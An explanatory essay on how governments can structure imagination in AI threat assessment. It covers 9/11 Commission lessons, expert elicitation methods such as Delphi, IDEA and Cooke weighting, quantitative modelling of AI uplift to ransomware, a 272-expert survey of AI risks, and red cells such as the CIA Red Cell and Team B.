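# Whose imagination should inform AI threat assessment, and how to structure it

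## Why does AI threat assessment need imagination?

A threat assessment is a government's judgement of which harms it may face, how likely each is and how much damage each would do. Officials use it to divide up money and attention before anything has happened. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead and anything that assessors rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Assessors cannot rate a harm that nobody has thought of, so the assessment leaves that out too.

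Such rules work poorly for artificial intelligence. Experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, new capabilities can appear abruptly, and some forecasts put severe AI risks well above the British cut-off. *Capability-Based Planning* proposes planning around what a government must be able to do in a crisis instead of ranking the threats. This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to imagine the range of crises to check the plan against.

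Most risk assessment starts from records. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, write down a simple model of the kind that insurers use:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events by then, and *Z* is the loss from each one. A drug regulator can estimate both the number of events and the loss from each. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, laboratory tests detect it, and patient records let someone count the cases. For catastrophes caused by AI, the count so far is of very little use to an assessor, because the systems change within months and a clean record covers products that people are already replacing. The loss from each event is an even bigger problem, because nobody can estimate it until someone has described the event.

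Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for events that people can list but cannot give odds to. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with AI, the list itself is incomplete. They also warn of the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. They sort events into those that people have observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Given unlimited time, every event would end up in the observed group. Imagination lets people identify some of them sooner, without anyone having to live through them.

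American insurers already use imagined attacks to assess terrorism risk. The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has sent them a scenario in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the south-west. No such bomb has gone off in any city, but the companies must estimate the property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims that would result.

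### The 9/11 Commission's finding

The best-known demand that governments organise their imagination came from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the al-Qaeda attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the Commission's final report, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Officials knew that al-Qaeda was dangerous but had not grasped the scale of the threat. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser who pressed hardest for action, asked a colleague a week before the attacks to picture a strike that killed "hundreds". The Commission concluded that government needed a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

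The Commission wrote, though, that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1998 the intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. In September a source walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. Nobody could corroborate either story, but a warning in nearly the same words as the second still reached the president. The CIA declassified 71 items from the president's daily briefs for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, and Kinnard (2026), in *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida*, quoted one from September 1998 warning that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city".

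Other officials worked out scenarios of their own. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said they could scramble fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer. In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among a handful of possible al-Qaeda plots, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, also planned for hijacked aircraft. According to a news report carried by OODA Loop, a security trade site, one of its drills had the World Trade Center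 as a target. NORAD's planners also considered having an airliner crash into the Pentagon in an exercise about a war in Korea, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

Generating a scenario is only the first step, and these scenarios failed at different points after it. Clarke's exercise exposed a gap in the defences, but nobody closed it. The FAA's analysts considered the right event but dismissed it because of a wrong assumption about what the hijackers wanted. The Pentagon idea at NORAD was never tested.

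The most useful part of the Commission's analysis describes what follow-up might have looked like. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence officers had developed a method for avoiding surprise attack. They would think about how an enemy might launch one, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to attacks using aircraft, and the Commission concluded that the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". Had analysts looked at the plot from the enemy's side, the Commission believed, they would soon have noticed that the terrorists' main constraint was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report did mention possible terrorist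 interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had raised suspicion. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it changed nothing because no one had set up the warning system to look for flight training.

This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, as the Commission acknowledged. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. Still, a few analysts could have completed the reasoning in an afternoon, and the only other requirement was someone with the job of acting on the result.

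The 9/11 Commission called for imagination to be made routine, but did not include this among its five main recommendations. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), all five were about organisation, including a national counterterrorism centre, a single head for the intelligence agencies and better information sharing. Agencies set up red cells after 2001, but the Commission had left open who should do the imagining and how.

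The same committee now applies the lesson to AI. It quotes Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who testified that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge" because the technology is moving faster than institutions are adapting and private companies hold the most important information. The committee recommends that the intelligence agencies address "Black Swan" risks from AI, such as a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, but concedes that no single approach will be enough.

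Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Lawson, who wrote a book on cybersecurity rhetoric, argues that officials in the 1990s imagined too much. They worried about every new technological threat, especially cyberattacks and germ weapons, and could not tell which deserved their attention. The Commission's findings lend this some support. It saw agencies regularly applying their warning methods to al-Qaeda only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the kind of threat that Lawson says preoccupied them.

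His further claim, that warnings about AI are today's distraction, seems to me to need more than the analogy.

Cyberattack scenarios were a poor guide to the threats of 2001, but the House committee's review describes Chinese intrusions into American critical infrastructure that went undetected for years. A scenario can be wrong for one decade and right for a later one, which is a reason to re-evaluate it periodically. Lawson is right, though, that imagination is no help without selection. A witness made the same point in testimony to Congress on the Commission's findings, Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report: Limitations of Imagination*, calling for good judgement, common sense and a sensible allocation of resources alongside creativity.

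### From scenario to preparation

The work therefore has four steps. First, people generate threat scenarios, each describing the actors and chain of events by which AI could lead to serious harm. Second, they evaluate how likely and how damaging each scenario is. Third, they choose indicators for the scenarios that matter most. Indicators are observable events, fixed in advance, that would make a scenario more or less likely. Fourth, the government prepares.

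A scenario has to be fairly detailed to be assessed this way, because an evaluator can't estimate anything from "AI helps terrorists". Carpenter and colleagues sketch a fuller one, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory at a school, company or government agency, and releases it on the New York subway. They particularly value stories in which a different action earlier on would have prevented the catastrophe. In this one, the model might have refused to help, or the laboratory might have kept the stranger out. Those are the places to look for indicators and to spend money on defences.

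Generating scenarios and evaluating them are separate tasks, and there are good reasons to give them to different people. Someone who must defend a probability tends to discard odd ideas early, as NORAD's planners did with the Pentagon scenario, and someone who has spent a month on a story may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one body write the narrative and experienced underwriters estimate its probability and cost. Their mathematical analysis favours keeping the two groups independent.

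### Whose imagination

It matters who writes the scenarios, because the stories officials hear narrow what they later consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) traces this in AI policy. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, treat regulation itself as the danger, while critical scholars of AI point to existing surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. A government that asked only one of these camps for threat scenarios would get a very different list than if it asked only the other.

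Governments have four organised ways of asking people about possible threats. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting specialists' judgements, usually as numbers with ranges, and combining them. A red cell is a small group inside or beside an agency that thinks as an adversary or challenges the accepted view. A superforecaster panel draws on generalists whose probability forecasts have been unusually accurate in scored tournaments. In a writer consultation, officials commission novelists or screenwriters to invent scenarios or stories. Fiction can alert officials to threats. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger from aircraft more to Tom Clancy's thrillers than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. AI models are a newer source and can generate or evaluate scenarios.

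A red cell does analysis from the enemy's perspective, which is what the Commission meant by "red team." AI developers, however, use "red teaming" to mean attacking a system to find its faults, for instance by writing prompts meant to draw out help with a biological weapon. Carpenter and colleagues point out that such tests are limited by the testers' assumptions about which hazards to look for. This kind of red teaming therefore needs threat scenarios before it can start.

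One of the three criteria for comparing the methods is novelty, meaning whether a method adds scenarios that others missed. Consulting widely does not guarantee novelty. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore, which thoroughly consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings. Anyone can invent a scenario that nobody else has bothered with, so novelty counts only when the scenario stands up to evaluation.

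A method is accurate if its judgements match events, but one event is rarely enough to tell. The FAA's analysts called a suicide hijacking unlikely. Good forecasters also sometimes call events unlikely that then happen, so the analysts' judgement was bad because of the reasoning behind it. A fair test of accuracy needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for the gravest AI scenarios.

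Independence is a method's ability to avoid groupthink, in which a group drifts towards agreement and neglects alternatives. People can stay silent out of deference as well as conviction. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, CIA analysts stopped distributing written reports on who was responsible. They presumed that the government did not want such reports circulated, according to the Commission's account, which the House committee quotes.

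## How does structured expert elicitation work, and what has it said about AI?

Structured expert elicitation puts the same questions to every specialist and combines their answers by a rule that the organisers chose beforehand. If a government called a meeting instead, the most senior or most confident person in the room might settle the answer, and nobody could reconstruct afterwards how the group reached it. The nuclear power industry has long used structured elicitation to estimate risks for which there is little data, and anyone assessing AI is in roughly the same position.

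Structured expert elicitation is mostly a tool for evaluation. The experts usually judge a list of events they are given, so someone else must imagine those events first.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is the oldest of the common protocols. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer separately and give reasons. The organiser then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert can revise their answers or keep them. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

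*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used Delphi to compare AI risks and gives two reasons for the rounds. Experts can learn from one another's arguments without knowing whose they are, which reduces the influence of status. The rounds also clear up disagreements that arise only because experts interpret a question differently. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "a major AI cyberattack" at 5%, thinking of a national blackout, and another says 40%, thinking of a hospital that loses its records. They may still agree on how likely each of those events is.

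IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that lets experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, runs it. Each expert first studies the evidence alone, estimates every quantity and writes down their reasoning. The organisers collect these estimates and lead a discussion focused on the quantities on which the experts differ most. Superforecasters join to question the experts' reasoning. Each expert then makes a second estimate, without having to agree with the group or change their first answer, and an analyst combines the second estimates.

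For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The four questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start from a best guess tend to draw too narrow a range around it, so experts using IDEA estimate the extremes first. The last question, about how sure they are of their range, lets the analyst compare answers. If two experts both answer 3% to 12%, but one is 90% sure and the other is 60% sure, the analyst fits a wider curve to the less confident answer.

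### Should better experts count for more?

Delphi and IDEA usually weight all experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers include "seed" questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low one and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

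The test measures calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the range, 18 inside it (nine on each side of the middle value) and one above. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke also scores informativeness, because an expert could capture almost every answer by giving uselessly wide ranges. The weight for expert *i* is

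$$w_i = C_i \times I_i \ \text{ if } C_i \ge \alpha, \qquad w_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where *C* is calibration, *I* is informativeness and *α* is a pass mark. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to one. The zero is a distinctive feature: as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of such methods, explains, experts who fall below the pass mark drop out of the combined answer altogether.

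The calibration score falls steeply with overconfidence. If two of 20 true values fall below an expert's ranges and two above, with the other 16 split evenly around the expert's middle values, the score is about 0.62. If five fall below and five above, it is about 0.00014. Informativeness varies much less, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence.

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the weighting with simple averaging in 45 cases, and the weighting scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two problems with this comparison. Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same formula that sets the weights, and on the same questions they had used to set them. Both choices favor the weighting, so it should score well even if it doesn't improve accuracy on other questions.

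A fair test of Cooke's weighting uses questions that weren't used to set the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports such a test with eight simulated experts, who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. When every expert kept some weight, Cooke's weighting cut the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the analyst instead chose the pass mark that gave the panel its best score on the seed questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared.

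Performance weighting looks less promising with real people. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) applied a different performance weighting from Cooke's to forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths in the United States. Weighting by past performance improved the computer models' combined forecast of deaths, but did not consistently improve the combined human forecasts. Whether it made the human forecast of deaths better or worse depended on how the researchers filled in the gaps when someone had skipped a week.

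Sample size may explain some of this. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, whose objection appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argue that ten seed questions are too few to show who is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any panel of busy specialists will make. A short test can still identify someone who is wildly overconfident, and most of the benefit probably comes from doing so.

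Suitable seed questions are especially hard to find for AI. Organisers could ask about last year's ransomware payments or a new model's test score, but someone who does well on those might be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic by 2030. Neither Murray's team nor Saeri's used performance weights. Weighting experts equally seems a reasonable default for now, with a few test questions to catch the worst overconfidence.

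### From a scenario to a number

None of these protocols specifies what the experts should estimate. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a six-step procedure for turning a threat scenario into questions that a specialist can answer. They developed it using cyberattacks.

The team first chooses scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and attack methods gives 560 possibilities. The team removes implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favours those with historical precedents and those in which AI seems likely to make the most difference. It then breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of groups that attempt the attack, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

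Take an invented case. A hundred criminal groups use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million:

$$100 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 10 \text{ million dollars} = 100 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

This is the baseline, the expected damage without AI. The 5% is hard to judge directly, so the team would split it into steps. They might estimate that attackers get into the network half the time, take control of it in 40% of those cases, and, once in control, lock up enough data to force a payment 25% of the time. Multiplying the three gives 5%.

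The next estimate is the AI uplift, meaning how much AI changes each factor. If an AI model raised the chance of success at the last step from 25% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 5% to 8%, and the expected damage from $100 million to $160 million a year. The extra $60 million is the risk that AI adds. If AI also saved the criminals enough time for a third attempt each year, the expected damage would reach $240 million. Because the factors multiply, modest help with two of them can more than double the expected damage.

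For the baseline, the team relies on incident records, case studies and specialist review. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, it gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasoning to match. The expert objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the expert proposed 60%. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, who knew that some of the numbers might be false. The team also described the evidence behind its original estimates for these steps as weak.

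Estimating uplift is harder because there are few records of how AI has helped attackers. Controlled trials could compare people working with and without AI, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method, notes that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials also can't test models that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask the experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve it and nothing harder, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack.

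The experts' answers form a curve relating benchmark score to risk, so an analyst can estimate the risk from a new model without reconvening the panel. Once the best models solve nearly everything in the benchmark, it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones, and the team has to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The team can use the resulting spread of possible losses to make statements such as "there is an X% chance that annual damage exceeds Y dollars".

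#### What can go wrong

Small errors in estimating each step of an attack compound. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time. An expert who puts each step at 90% will conclude that it works about 35% of the time, more than three times the true rate. Splitting a scenario more finely makes each question easier but adds more estimates whose errors can compound. Murray and colleagues also note that experts may each picture a different way of carrying out a step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that anyone could carry out.

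They also expect their method to underestimate risk when a few enormous disasters cause most of the damage. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average case, so the team recommends modelling extreme losses separately. This is a serious gap for a threat assessment, since extreme losses are often the reason for doing one.

The choice of scenarios is also biased towards attacks that have happened before. The paper accepts this and argues that novel attacks are probably a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That is fair for a one-year estimate of cybercrime, but a government looking further ahead should worry more about the bias, because a filter that favours precedent might well have excluded a suicide hijacking in 1999.

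Finally, the procedure takes a lot of work. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. In the companion paper, human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, while AI models simulated the panel for the other scenarios.

I think the main benefit is having to write the steps down, more than the total itself. If one step holds attackers back and AI removes that obstacle, defenders know where to spend money. The models also yield testable predictions. One model implies that once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which the attackers steal data as well as locking it. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to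 see. Such a rise would be the kind of indicator that the 9/11 Commission found was missing for aircraft attacks.

### What 272 experts said

The largest Delphi study of AI risks asked a much broader question: how much harm would 24 kinds of AI risk do by 2030? Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but the team says the bank did not influence the analysis.

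The researchers found experts through a database of authors and conference attendees, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The team could track responses for the database and the recommendations, where 163 of the 826 people it invited completed the survey. About 45% of the panel worked at universities, 5% in government and 3 to 4% at leading AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe.

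The 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They run from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of qualified judges ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" covered, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario,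 in which companies and governments made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
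| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and "inequality and unemployment". None of the 24 fell below 5%.

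The order within the table means very little, because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale and the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals show only how much the panel's average could have shifted with a different sample of similar experts, not how far that average might be from the truth.

When the team asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns from the full list, the answers varied widely, and only 26.8% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity, perhaps because people worry about harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

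#### How far did the experts move?

In October and November, the experts saw how the panel had answered in the previous round, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. An AI model had written at least some of the summaries. The experts could then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final ratings but give no overall figure for how much they changed. A Delphi study needs that figure because without it a reader can't tell whether the discussion changed minds. To save time, the organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged. The published comments show some movement in both directions. One expert raised their rating of education's vulnerability to interacting AI agents from minimal to high after reading others' arguments. Another, who thought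 that every part of the AI industry was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

The team did set a consensus test for two other questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, among other conditions. Experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They rated users and the public as most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI.

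Severity had no such test, because the experts gave probability distributions instead of single ratings. It is also where they disagreed most on the question that matters for a threat assessment. Saeri and colleagues say the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe. An average of 21% can come from a panel in which nearly everyone says 21%, or from one in which most say 5% and a minority say 80%. Officials would want to respond to those two panels quite differently.

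### How much can the percentages bear?

The organisers fixed the list of risks before the experts saw it. Some Delphi studies begin by asking participants to propose items, but this one did not, so it could rank known categories but was unlikely to discover new ones. The categories are also very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf chatbot. The authors reply that finer categories would have overburdened participants, who were already rating 24 risks several times. They chose the MIT list because it was the most comprehensive available, and they accept that some catastrophes do not fit neatly into it.

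A bigger problem is that the word "catastrophic" covers very different harms. American transport regulators have valued a life at more than $10 million in cost-benefit analysis. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The experts' comments suggest that this range affected their answers. One expert, writing about false information, pointed to the worldwide cost of scams and doubted that anyone could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years. For that expert, predicting a catastrophe was close to predicting that present trends would continue, while another who gave the same risk a high number might have had civil war in mind.

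The authors largely agree. They write that a lasting global dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that their scale has a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The gap appeared when six experts tried out the survey and found the original threshold of $10 billion too low. The authors think some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover so many kinds of harm. That is a good reason to accept the scale for sorting risks into rough groups, but the individual percentages are still hard to use, because a minister learns little from a 13% chance of a catastrophe without knowing which catastrophe.

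The percentages also summarise expert opinion "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", as Saeri and colleagues state in a note. Nobody has observed how often AI causes catastrophes in comparable five-year periods. But MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a headline that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", as though this had been measured. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the percentages. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more, but the experts were never asked about the combined chance, and the catastrophes probably overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings.

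The estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant judged the severity of risks in their own field, where concern may be greatest. The authors raise both points and add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weak support, since 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude and would lead to very different policies.

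Another objection is about what the experts were comparing AI with. When Slattery announced the results on a forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they would barely change, AI might not have added much danger and might just be involved in everything, including whatever goes wrong. A panel member had asked a similar question during the study, which was whether "harm" meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

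Murray and colleagues' method has a clear advantage here. Experts first estimate the damage without AI, so the $60 million in the ransomware example is only the damage AI adds. The Delphi study has no such baseline, so its 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could include attacks that used AI but would have happened without it.

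## What do red cells do, and does playing the adversary work?

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated a list of risks that someone else had drawn up. A red cell looks for what such a list leaves out and reports it to senior officials. "Red" refers to the Soviet Red Army, which NATO planned against in the 1950s and 1960s, but people now use the label loosely. For example, France's Red Team Defence, which the French foreign policy institute Ifri discusses in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, is a consultation with novelists.

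### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA had considered a unit of this kind long before 2001. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and American intelligence did not foresee the attack. On the day the war began, the agency judged in its daily bulletin that for Egypt "a military initiative makes little sense". William Colby, the director, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff spent most of a year studying whether a permanent devil's advocate could work, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023), a history in the CIA's own journal.

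Most of the managers the staff interviewed disliked the idea. Some said that a person assigned to disagree, unlike a sincere dissenter, drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agency had no reason to think correct. The staff also noticed that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that Colby ever made a decision.

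Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, had a good reply to the question about policymakers. He thought the challenge should be aimed at the analysts, to remind them of something they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. The challenger would need to come without the analysts' preconceptions and without having read all the latest intelligence, but would not need to know more than they did.

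CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on lines that Shryock would have recognised. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, said that the cell had six or seven members and that Tenet deliberately chose nobody who specialised in terrorism. Tenet told them to "piss off" senior officials. Their memos carried a different stamp from ordinary CIA analysis so that no reader would mistake a provocation for the agency's judgement.

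The cell's members were still insiders. Clement notes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that most came from the CIA's own analysis directorate, and that analysts from other agencies later joined for limited tours. The cell was therefore separate from the specialists it challenged but still connected to the agency. A former member told The Cipher Brief, in *Assessing the Cyber Threat to the Nation's Water Supply*, that a lack of supporting intelligence never stopped the cell from writing about an idea, and that it concentrated on unlikely events with large effects.

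The cell worked only on terrorism for about a year, until Tenet widened its remit to everything the CIA covered. It produced about six reports a month if the numbering was continuous, since a report from 13 March 2003, about Saddam Hussein going into exile, was number 107.

Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the cell, explained in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* why such units become unpopular. A specialist who has studied a country for 20 years may find that the cell, without asking, has presented a policymaker with a possibility the specialist ruled out long ago. Henshaw thinks a cell without a protector at the top ends up marginalised or disbanded. Zenko likewise treats the boss's support as the main condition for success. One of his examples is a small FAA team, formed in 1995, that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its findings, but the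 agency did little about them.

Marchio calls the CIA's red cell a success, and Zenko says it has "tremendous appeal and traction". Richard Haass, who chaired Zenko's event and had been in government after 2001, was less sure, because officials can easily dismiss anything labelled contrarian. All three were talking about influence, which is easier to observe than accuracy. A cell that writes about unlikely events should be wrong most of the time, so even a full list of its hits and misses would be hard to interpret without probabilities attached to its predictions.

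### Team B

Distance from the official analysts doesn't help much if the people choosing a team's members already know which answer they want. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that hardliners in the Ford administration did not believe the CIA's conclusion that the United States was ahead.

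Bush and a committee of the board picked the members of three outside panels, the "B Teams", to compete with the CIA's usual analysts, "Team A". The outsiders could see all the intelligence. Two of the panels, on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, worked constructively and attracted no publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, took on the much broader subject of Soviet aims. Someone promptly leaked its report, which Marchio describes as a "lengthy polemic intent on discrediting Team A analysts". Historians generally think the panel overstated Soviet strength.

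Team B's other two panels are also informative, though people who cite Team B as a warning usually mean only Pipes's. The same people chose all three panels, and all three had the same access to secrets, so much of the difference in their results probably came from how broad their questions were. Evidence about a missile's accuracy limits how wrong a panel can be, while almost any evidence can fit a theory about Soviet intentions. A red cell on AI would give a more reliable answer about whether a particular model could help an amateur grow a pathogen than about what China ultimately wants from AI.

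In 2005 a presidential commission on the failed intelligence about Iraqi weapons recommended contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but it criticised Team B for always taking a harder line. By that standard, an AI red cell should sometimes argue that the official assessment exaggerates a threat.

### The Department of Homeland Security's outsiders

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew on a much wider range of people for its Analytic Red Cell. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009) summarises a June 2004 *Washington Post* article that describes day-long sessions in leased offices near Washington. About 20 people attended, including futurists, philosophers, programmers and a pop musician. They split into small groups, each with a different question about how terrorists might attack.

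In *Heroes For A Day*, the thriller writer Brad Meltzer recalls thinking the first phone call was a prank. For several months, the staff emailed him targets and he invented ways of attacking them. He then joined a group with a chemist, a professor of Middle Eastern studies who suggested motives, and former CIA and FBI employees who pointed out security flaws. Meltzer says the group could "flatten some piece of America in minutes", and that he went home terrified by how easy it was.

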